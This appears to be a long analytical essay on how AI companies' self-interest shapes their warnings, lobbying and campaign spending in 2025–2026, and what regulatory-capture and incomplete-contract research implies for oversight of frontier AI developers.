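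Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a proposed rule would seriously slow American AI. If it would, there is a 95% chance that the affected companies would warn her. But because they dislike the rule, there is an 80% chance they would give the same warning even if it wouldn't seriously slow AI. In 1,000 such cases, the companies would give 285 true warnings in the 300 where the rule would seriously slow AI, and 560 false warnings in the other 700. Only 285 of the 845 warnings would be true, so hearing one should raise her estimate from 30% to just 34%.

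Now suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's new model has a serious flaw, and the company admits that it does. Companies dislike admitting flaws, so this one might do so only 30% of the time when the flaw is real. It might also do so 3% of the time when there is no flaw, perhaps because an engineer misread a test. In 1,000 such cases there would be 90 true admissions and 21 false ones, so her estimate should rise to 81%.

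The table also shows what she should conclude if the company stays silent. She starts at 30% in every case.

| What the company does | Chance of this if the rule is damaging or the flaw is real | Chance of this if not | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the rule would slow American AI | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Gives no such warning | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Admits a serious flaw in its model | 30% | 3% | 81% |
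| Admits no flaw | 70% | 97% | 24% |

If a company that complains about nearly every rule doesn't complain about a particular one, that rule is probably fairly harmless. But it is only slightly reassuring when a company doesn't admit to a flaw, because most companies would keep quiet even if there were one.

The self-interested warning still raised her estimate a little. It would be evidence that the rule was harmless only if companies were more likely to give the warning when it was false. "The industry hates this rule, so it must be a good one" is therefore bad reasoning. A company can also regain much of the credibility it loses to self-interest by publishing its data, because people can then judge the data instead of the company.

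### What the interest predicts

A legislator could ignore everything a company said and still learn something from its interest. If a lenient regulator would be worth billions to a company, the company will probably try to get one, however honest its staff are. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how the AI industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. The interviews provide informed opinions about what companies do, but they don't measure how well it works.

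Pressure for profit supports arguments on both sides of the debate about public control. It can distort a company's decisions about safety, which is a reason for outside checks. But the company will also put pressure on whoever does the checking. Lawmakers can plan for this without accusing anyone of bad faith, just as a bank may require two signatures on a large payment. For example, they could bar developers from choosing their own evaluators.

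### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies don't always want fewer rules. In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed the cost of new regulations. He writes in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules.

Yandle's explanation starts with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists, who disapprove of drinking, support these laws and give the public a good reason for them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, make money from the laws because their legal competitors are closed for the day.

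The R Street Institute applies the theory to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists, which would make the large developers the bootleggers. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), dominant technology companies often promote their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that competitors with less money will struggle to comply.

Goodin observed that people tend to put aside selfish wishes when they have to make a decision together. Anthropologists in Thailand found that villagers often voted differently on public works from how they had said they would, because the community's needs came to matter more to them during the discussion. Goodin suggests that voters can act on principle partly because one vote almost never decides an election. A company lobbying over a clause worth billions does not have that freedom. It will also talk about the public interest,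 but this is weak evidence of what it wants.

Yandle's theory explains how a rule wins support, not whether the rule is good. A Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers profit, as long as most drinkers don't buy from them instead. A useful test is whether any part of a rule helps the bootleggers without helping the Baptists, as a $10 million license fee for every AI developer would. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on this test because its strictest duties apply only to the largest developers and would do little to keep out a startup. The bill's override of state laws deserves more suspicion, since it would save companies money without making any model safer.

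Deregulation can have its own bootleggers and Baptists. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, calls the pattern universal and applies it to the deregulation of the time. In AI, people who sincerely worry about free speech or China can make the public case for light rules that enrich investors.

### Companies that warn about their own products

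In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up and that companies had to slow down. Most people would believe a car company that said its cars were too dangerous, because it would have so much to lose, but many critics are less willing to believe Amodei.

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The company may agree with the administration in many areas, but that doesn't answer the charge of regulatory capture.

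Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* describes a similar accusation that OpenAI's chief executive made in April 2026. Altman was selling a competing product, and by September he was giving alarming warnings himself.

The suspicion that AI labs exaggerate the danger as "a kind of backdoor marketing tactic" is older than either dispute, and *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers, quotes it. *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), an Associated Press report in Hürriyet Daily News, adds that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in the report that the big companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller ones. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction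 draws attention away from present dangers such as AI in warfare.

In effect, these critics think a company would often give such a warning even if it weren't true. If the chance of a false admission rose from 3% to 20%, the legislator's estimate would reach only 39% instead of 81%. At 30%, the admission wouldn't change her estimate.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Two of the three scientists best known for inventing deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, but he runs a $3 billion AI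 company, so his reassurance should be discounted as much as one from any other AI company.

Some AI company employees have risked or given up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up even more when he quit Anthropic in September 2026. Few people would do this for a belief they didn't hold. That doesn't prove them right, though, and public resignations seldom come from employees who aren't worried.

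Alexander also shows that Amodei's fears came before his company. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI labs form a coalition to avoid a dangerous race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Private conversations like this are better evidence than a public essay because there were no customers or voters to impress.

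A legislator could ignore every warning from an AI company and still find plenty of worried experts with less to gain, so the case for taking the danger seriously doesn't depend on the companies' word. But those experts' worries don't show that the companies are proposing the right rules.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. He notes that the company was ahead of its rivals and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling its shares. Amodei writes in his own essay that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A joint slowdown would keep the leading company ahead, so asking for one is much weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than slowing down alone.

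Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. Karpf replies that the bank supervisors are effective only because the law puts them there. He predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there.

Karpf is less fair when he treats the whole plan as self-regulation, since Amodei had asked governments to require the same access at other companies. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law with testing, audits and limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The limited release of Mythos supports that claim, but the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October doesn't, because it would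 have made a dangerous model harder to stop. It is sensible to give Anthropic's warnings some weight as testimony and to read its bills as skeptically as any other company's.

### Officials have interests too

According to Yandle, regulators try to avoid blame for mistakes, trouble with enforcement and complaints from legislators. They therefore prefer simple rules that treat everyone alike, even when a more flexible rule would achieve the same thing for less money. An official who wants a larger budget also has a reason to say that AI is dangerous, whether or not it is.

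Officials may have business ties too. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described Sacks as a venture capitalist. When Sacks said that Anthropic was hurting startups, he was defending the kind of company that venture capitalists invest in. That is a reason to ask him for evidence, but his argument could still be right.

The same applies to the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5's safeguards, in which officials were defending their decision and Anthropic wanted to sell its product. The public would have learned more from a published test by someone with no stake in the result than from either side's assurances.

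## How far self-interest shapes what AI companies say and obtain

The AI industry spent heavily in 2026 to influence who would write its rules. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, more than in any earlier election, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which used a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. The total shows how strongly the donors wanted influence, but it doesn't measure how much they gained.

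### Two networks with different aims

Most of the money came from two networks. One is Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants a single federal policy in place of state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The super PAC has one arm for Democratic candidates, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. By April the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

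Leading the Future says it supports sensible rules to protect children and privacy. But its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has opposed state regulation, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the network's super PACs. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of those super PACs. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that super PAC more than $2 million, so some OpenAI staff were funding opponents of a group that their own president helped fund.

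*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Yet in the second quarter of 2026 the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic super PAC. The nonprofit has other donors and doesn't have to name them, so outsiders can't tell whose money went to the super PAC. The condition also restricts less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work leaves the group more to spend on campaigns.

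In what journalists often describe as a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic gave company money, while the OpenAI-linked money in Leading the Future came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The difference matters legally, but a company's president is unlikely to spend $25 million on policies that would hurt the company.

### The Alex Bores primary

The networks spent more on the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, than on any other race. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another assembly member.

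Published totals for the race range from $21 million to more than $40 million, mainly because they count different groups. The two networks spent just over $23 million, which matches the figure for groups linked to the two companies in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million for Bores instead of $15 million. The extra $4 million is about what two smaller groups spent on him. You Can Push Back, started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and Dream NYC had spent about $580,000 by an early count in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

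WYSU also gives a total of more than $29 million for all AI and tech groups. The figure of more than $40 million covers every outside group, including those with no interest in AI. Sledge's count for the two networks alone is $21.3 million, slightly less than the others, probably because he included different filings and affiliates.

The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* quotes a spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy as saying that candidates like Bores "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech". That description is odd because the campaign has so much money from a big AI company behind it.

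Neither network gained much from its spending. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. He had been expected to win anyway, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million into supporting him. On election night, Lasher told the two companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to think that anyone who pushes for AI rules without consulting the industry will become a target, while Public First wants them to expect help if they push for rules. Lasher had backed the same law without becoming a target, which suggests that the risk comes from leading the effort. If the threat works, it will mainly stop politicians from introducing bills, so no one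 will be able to count the bills it prevented.

### The November results

By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries and one had lost, according to a news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

A super PAC can get a high win rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI groups took as their model. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

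The AI groups were even more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

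Leading the Future also lost in Montana, where it had spent about $590,000 on the Republican Aaron Flint. Public First spent about $857,000 on a Republican in Florida who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. Most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In October, Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

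Those defeats don't show that voters were punishing candidates for AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so many of these Republicans might have lost even without AI donors' money. Chow also thinks anger over data centers contributed to the Democrats' victories. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day, but a person can object to a nearby data center without having an opinion on who should test frontier models. In one survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues.

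Donors can also buy access without changing who wins. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists direct contributions from AI companies' executives and other industry-linked donors. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, received about $109,000, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, about $104,000. Both held safe seats, so the donors were almost certainly not trying to save them from defeat.

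Leading the Future got part of what it wanted, because Congress passed no binding law on frontier models. But the network did not achieve its main goal, which was for Congress to override the state laws. Congress's divisions and workload explain both results at least as well as the donations do.

### Lobbying

Companies also lobby legislators year-round. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, together spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to a disclosure-report analysis cited by WYSU. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled from a year earlier to $1.56 million, and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $1.02 million. At that pace, Anthropic would spend about $6.2 million over the year and OpenAI about $4.1 million.

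The $50.9 million isn't all for AI policy. Meta and Alphabet also lobby on antitrust, taxes, privacy and children's safety, and the disclosure reports don't divide the spending by subject. The number of lobbyists gives a better idea of the imbalance. The number working on AI in Washington rose 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them, according to figures in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*

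A congressional staffer interviewed for that study said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore praise a rule in public while an association it helps to fund tries to stop it. The study also cites reporting that many companies supported regulation much less in private than in public.

### OpenAI's changing position

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of ability. The agency could revoke a developer's license if the developer broke its safety standards.

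A month later, *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to soften its AI Act. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 shouldn't automatically count as high-risk, a label that would have brought strict duties. The version of the act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't apply the label to these systems by default, although it set some separate duties for their developers.

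OpenAI's two positions are consistent, since Altman wanted licenses only for models far more powerful than GPT-3. But the company was asking for strict rules on models that didn't exist yet while resisting them on the models it was already selling.

By March 2025 OpenAI had stopped asking for licenses. In a submission to the White House, it complained of 781 AI bills in the states and asked the federal government to shield developers from state rules in return for their voluntary cooperation with a federal agency. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 the company asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluations before release.

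Politics and business explain the timing of OpenAI's shifts on regulation better than the danger does, though its leaders may have sincerely changed their minds each time. Models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, so a company guided only by the danger should have wanted more oversight, not less. President Biden's officials were preparing AI rules in 2023, and President Trump's were removing them in 2025. By the fall of 2026, the government was limiting releases without clear rules, and a law would at least have made OpenAI's obligations clear.

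### Three state bills

State bills are a harder test of what companies want because they have exact wording and could soon become law. The table shows how three bills changed and what the two companies did.

| Bill | What lawmakers removed or softened | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California; vetoed September 2024 | A new state agency for frontier models; criminal penalties for false statements; most of the state's power to sue before any harm occurred | Opposed it and called for federal rules instead | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
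| SB 53, California; signed September 2025 | Yearly outside audits, which would have begun in 2030 | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European standards instead | Endorsed it three weeks before the governor signed it |
| RAISE Act, New York; signed December 2025 | A ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm; maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, cut to $1 million and $3 million | Supported the final agreement | A co-founder criticized an early version; the company supported the final agreement |

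Lawmakers weakened all three bills, in each case dropping something that companies disliked. Anthropic had asked California to remove the new agency from SB 1047, along with lawsuits against companies that had not yet caused harm, and the legislature largely agreed. This is good evidence that lawmakers listened, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to. A new agency might have been slow, and it is difficult to sue a company fairly before it hurts anyone.

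Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is the clearest case of a company supporting a law that binds it. The law required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework much like the one required. A former congressional staffer in the 2024 interviews thought some large companies support rules because they would have to change little to comply. Still, Anthropic could have stayed silent, and the law exposes it to fines if it breaks its own framework.

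Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported SB 1047 in August 2024, though it would have covered his company's largest models. His support was consistent with his years of warnings about AI. The bill would also have bound his rivals, including OpenAI, which he was suing. Google and Meta opposed it.

AI companies responded differently to Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models in the summer of 2025. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. All five had the same broad interest in low costs, so that interest alone can't explain why they split.

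Anthropic has been more consistent than OpenAI, but not completely consistent. Its $20 million went to a group that opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards, according to WYSU. Eight months later, Anthropic's own draft bill would have replaced state safety rules with weak federal ones. OpenAI supported the final RAISE Act in December 2025, and its president then helped fund a campaign against one of the law's authors.

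### What experts on AI policy thought

Kevin Wei and three colleagues conducted 17 expert interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in early 2024, excluding anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence.

They also didn't worry much about the kind of capture that Stigler made famous, in which large companies use strict rules to keep out new ones. Most feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one said that barriers to entry don't matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Ball partly agrees and notes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

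The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047 and before either super PAC network existed, so the experts might answer differently now. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that we should expect more capture in AI than elsewhere because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Those conditions make capture more likely but don't show that it has happened.

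### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for regulatory capture in 100 news articles. They first listed 27 ways companies gain influence, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and complaining of unfair treatment, and then found 249 examples in the articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and cases in which companies ignored existing laws or stretched their meaning. The argument that companies and officials used most often was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the articles.

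The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles, so they can't show how common lobbying is. Twenty-five came from the researchers' own collection of articles that seemed relevant to capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over Europe's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second.

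Two researchers labeled each of the 100 articles separately before discussing it. Their labels matched exactly for 21 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They settled the differences together, which probably removed some plain mistakes. But if trained readers with the same instructions disagree that often, the categories are hard to apply.

The definitions are also broad. The researchers found at least one form of capture in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. Some entries on the list, such as sponsoring an event or playing down a risk, are attempts to gain influence that may fail. An executive's claim that a rule would slow innovation could be true, and the study doesn't test whether it was.

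Birhane and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that they don't measure how much capture occurs or whether it changed any rule. In their public summary, they go further and call the industry's control of regulation a significant threat to the rule of law. The list is useful for deciding what to look for, but the number 249 means little by itself.

### Evidence in public comments

When a federal agency is weighing a rule, it usually has to invite public comments and consider them. Companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the staff to check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this information capture.

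Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the idea on 40 federal dockets, the public files on a proposed rule or a request for information. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, duplicates and mass mailings. They then used language models to find the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did.

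The researchers expected companies to cite their own work more than others do, because an earlier study had found this among food companies. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but this was no more than for other groups once the researchers allowed for chance. Across all groups, 38 organizations of several kinds produced 55% of the self-citations. Preprints, which are papers that haven't yet gone through peer review, made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat the preprint result as a lead for further study because it rests on only 117 business citations.

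These results are good evidence that companies aren't overwhelming agencies with references, but weaker evidence about how much influence companies have. A company may not need to cite sources if officials already regard it as the expert, and it can make its case in private meetings, in congressional testimony or through the press. The study also couldn't measure what agencies did with the comments, because many of the dockets never led to a rule.

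The paper also reviews research on other subjects, which has produced mixed findings. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had too much influence on federal rules, but later studies with more data found that businesses did have too much. Alexander Love examined 854 rules issued from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text didn't change. Agencies often cited comments from wealthy groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court.

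### How wrong cost forecasts tend to be

AI companies often warn that a rule will be expensive. The best-known check on such forecasts is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), in which the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

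Most of these forecasts came from government agencies, so the study can't show how much companies exaggerate. Agencies get much of their cost information from companies, but they also made other mistakes, often expecting a rule to affect more factories than it did or more companies to obey it. In those cases the benefits were probably smaller than expected as well. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high. The main exception was rules that used economic incentives, where companies found cheaper methods than anyone had predicted.

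The American program to reduce acid rain, which let power companies trade permits to emit sulfur dioxide, is an example. Before it began, some industry estimates put the cost as high as $1,500 a ton, but for most of the 1990s the permits sold for less than $200. Part of the reason was that railroads had begun to deliver low-sulfur coal more cheaply, so the power companies could have been this wrong without lying.

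AI companies would probably find cheaper ways to pass an audit too, especially if the law set a goal and let them choose the method. But the study covered direct costs such as equipment and labor, so a legislator can't use it to judge whether a month's delay would make a developer lose its lead over a Chinese rival, which is the harm AI companies warn about most.

### What drug trials show about paid research

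People have studied the effect of financial interest on research most closely in medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Too few papers covered side effects to tell whether sponsorship affected those results.

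The sponsored studies weren't generally worse by the usual measures of quality, and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias probably came from choices that those measures miss. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose a dose that favors its drug, or decline to publish a disappointing result. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would explain some of the difference without any bias.

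AI developers have at least as much freedom in testing their own models as drug companies have in testing their own drugs. They choose which dangerous abilities to look for, how hard to try to bring them out, and which results to publish. American law requires companies to register most drug trials in advance, so outsiders can notice when results aren't published, but there is no such register for AI safety tests. However, outsiders can repeat many of these tests cheaply once a model is public, while few people could afford to repeat a large drug trial.

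The 27% figure therefore can't be applied to AI, but research paid for by an AI company can likewise meet the usual standards and still favor that company. Checking the quality of a developer's test report is not enough if the developer alone chose the tests.

### What would prove capture

Proving that AI companies had captured New York's legislature or governor when the state weakened the RAISE Act would require showing that the companies caused the changes and that the changes hurt the public.

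For the first part, she could compare successive drafts with the wording companies requested and check when officials met with them. A match wouldn't be enough, because a rule can fit one group's wishes without that group having captured anyone, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, warns. Governor Hochul's office also had an independent reason for the changes, to bring the law closer to California's. Emails or testimony showing that officials preferred the original text and gave way under pressure would be much stronger evidence.

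It is harder to judge whether losing the release ban hurt the public. The 17 experts interviewed in 2024 named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. Someone who cares most about catastrophes will see the loss of the ban as a serious defeat for the public, while someone who cares most about innovation may see it as an improvement. The researcher would have to set her standard in advance to avoid choosing whichever one gives the answer she wants. She could ask, for example, whether the ban would have stopped releases that independent testers judged dangerous, and how many useful models it would have delayed.

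The June restrictions on Anthropic's models are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies simply control their federal regulators. But outsiders can't compare what the companies asked for with what they got until officials publish their testing framework.

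## When rules and contracts are not enough

Even rules that lobbying hasn't weakened are incomplete. A law can require an AI company to test a new model for hacking ability, but it can't easily specify how inventive the testers should be or how long they should keep looking after a week of finding nothing. A company can therefore save money by testing less thoroughly without breaking the law.

A quality is non-contractible if it matters but nobody can write it into a contract or rule precisely enough to enforce. Prisons, armies and airport checkpoints depend on such qualities. Economists have used the idea to work out when a government should do a job with its own staff instead of paying or regulating a company.

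### The power to decide what the contract leaves open

The best-known version is in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). They imagine a government that wants a manager to run a service, such as a prison. A contract sets the price and describes the basic service. Once work starts, the manager can look for ways to cut costs, which tend to lower quality, and ways to improve quality, which tend to raise costs. The contract is too vague to rule out either.

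Who owns a prison matters because a contract can't cover everything, and the owner decides whatever it leaves open. If a contract could cover everything, the government could demand the same from a company as from its own employees. A private owner can hire cheaper guards without asking anyone. But if he thinks of a way to make the prison safer, he earns nothing from it unless the government agrees to pay, so he has to share the gain. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, and the government can replace him and keep using some of his ideas.

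Hart and colleagues point out that one can treat any regulation as an incomplete contract. Their reasoning is therefore also relevant to companies, such as AI developers, that sell to the public under government rules.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | Effort the manager puts into cutting costs |
| i | Effort the manager puts into improving quality |
| c(e) | Money that the cost-cutting saves |
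| b(e) | Damage that the cost-cutting does to quality |
| β(i) | Value of the improvement in quality, minus what it costs to provide |
| λ | Share of the gains from a public manager's ideas that the government can't get without him, from 0 to 1 |

Everything except λ is an amount of money, and effort counts at what it costs the manager. A private owner chooses e and i to maximize

c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i

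He keeps everything he saves. He gets only half of β(i), because the theory assumes that he and the government split the gains from any new bargain equally. The damage, b(e), doesn't appear at all, since the public bears it. A public manager maximizes

(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

Here the government takes the damage into account before approving a cut. But the manager bargains only over λ, the share of the value that depends on him, and he gets half of that. If λ is 0.5, he receives a quarter of the value he creates, so he has little reason to try hard at anything.

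Suppose that c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = 0.5. The square roots mean each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. A private owner keeps cutting costs until one more unit of effort would save only one more unit of money, which happens at e = 4, when he has saved 8. He stops improving quality at i = 1, when the improvement is worth 4. The amount of damage his savings do doesn't affect either choice.

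The next table compares him with a public manager when the damage is large, b(e) = 3√e, and when it is small, b(e) = √e. The 1997 paper assumes that damage grows at least in proportion to effort, but a square root keeps the arithmetic simple and gives the same kind of result. Total surplus is the savings plus the better quality, minus the damage and both kinds of effort. It leaves out the value of the basic service, which is the same in every case.

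| | Large damage, private | Large damage, public | Small damage, private | Small damage, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs, e | 4 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Effort on quality, i | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Savings, c(e) | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Damage, b(e) | 6 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Value of better quality, β(i) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total surplus | 1.0 | 1.86 | 5.0 | 2.73 |

Private ownership is much better when the hidden damage is small and worse when it is large. With these numbers, private and public ownership are equally good when each dollar saved does about 63 cents of damage. The private prison is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower than the public one's. When the damage is small, its quality is slightly higher because the private owner works harder on improvements.

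Neither arrangement comes close to the best possible result, a surplus of 4.25 with large damage and 6.25 with small damage. The public manager does badly mainly because he gets little credit for his ideas. If the government couldn't do without him, so that λ was 1, the surplus under public ownership in the large-damage case would rise from 1.86 to 3.19. Public ownership would then be better once each dollar saved did more than 33 cents of damage. How many jobs a state should do itself therefore depends heavily on how it treats its staff.

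Economists disagree about why public managers have weak incentives. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes the problem to soft budgets, where governments tend to cover managers' overspending, rather than to how easily governments can replace managers. If that is right, giving the head of a state AI laboratory a secure job wouldn't help much unless the government also refused to cover the laboratory's overspending.

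Hart and colleagues also assume that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. That may be true of cheaper prison food, but an AI company could save a few million dollars by skipping a safety test and contribute to billions in damage. Their theory therefore probably understates the case for public control of dangerous models.

### From prisons to nuclear weapons

In the 1990s, American private prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner than public ones, mostly because they paid guards less. Their contracts could be very detailed. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for prisons, covering details such as calories and the time between meals. But on the use of force, the standards required little more than a written policy limiting it to cases such as self-defense and preventing escapes. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, because it requires AI developers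 to publish a safety framework but lets them decide much of what the framework requires.

A Tennessee review rated one private and two public prisons highly. Yet over 15 months the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the public ones reported 21 and 51. The state thought the prisons might have counted injuries differently.

In New Jersey, a company called ESMOR won a contract to hold immigrants awaiting deportation, partly by planning to pay low wages. Some of its guards had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also given its guards less training than the contract required, and the immigration service had not done all it could to enforce the contract, so a better contract would not have fixed either failure.

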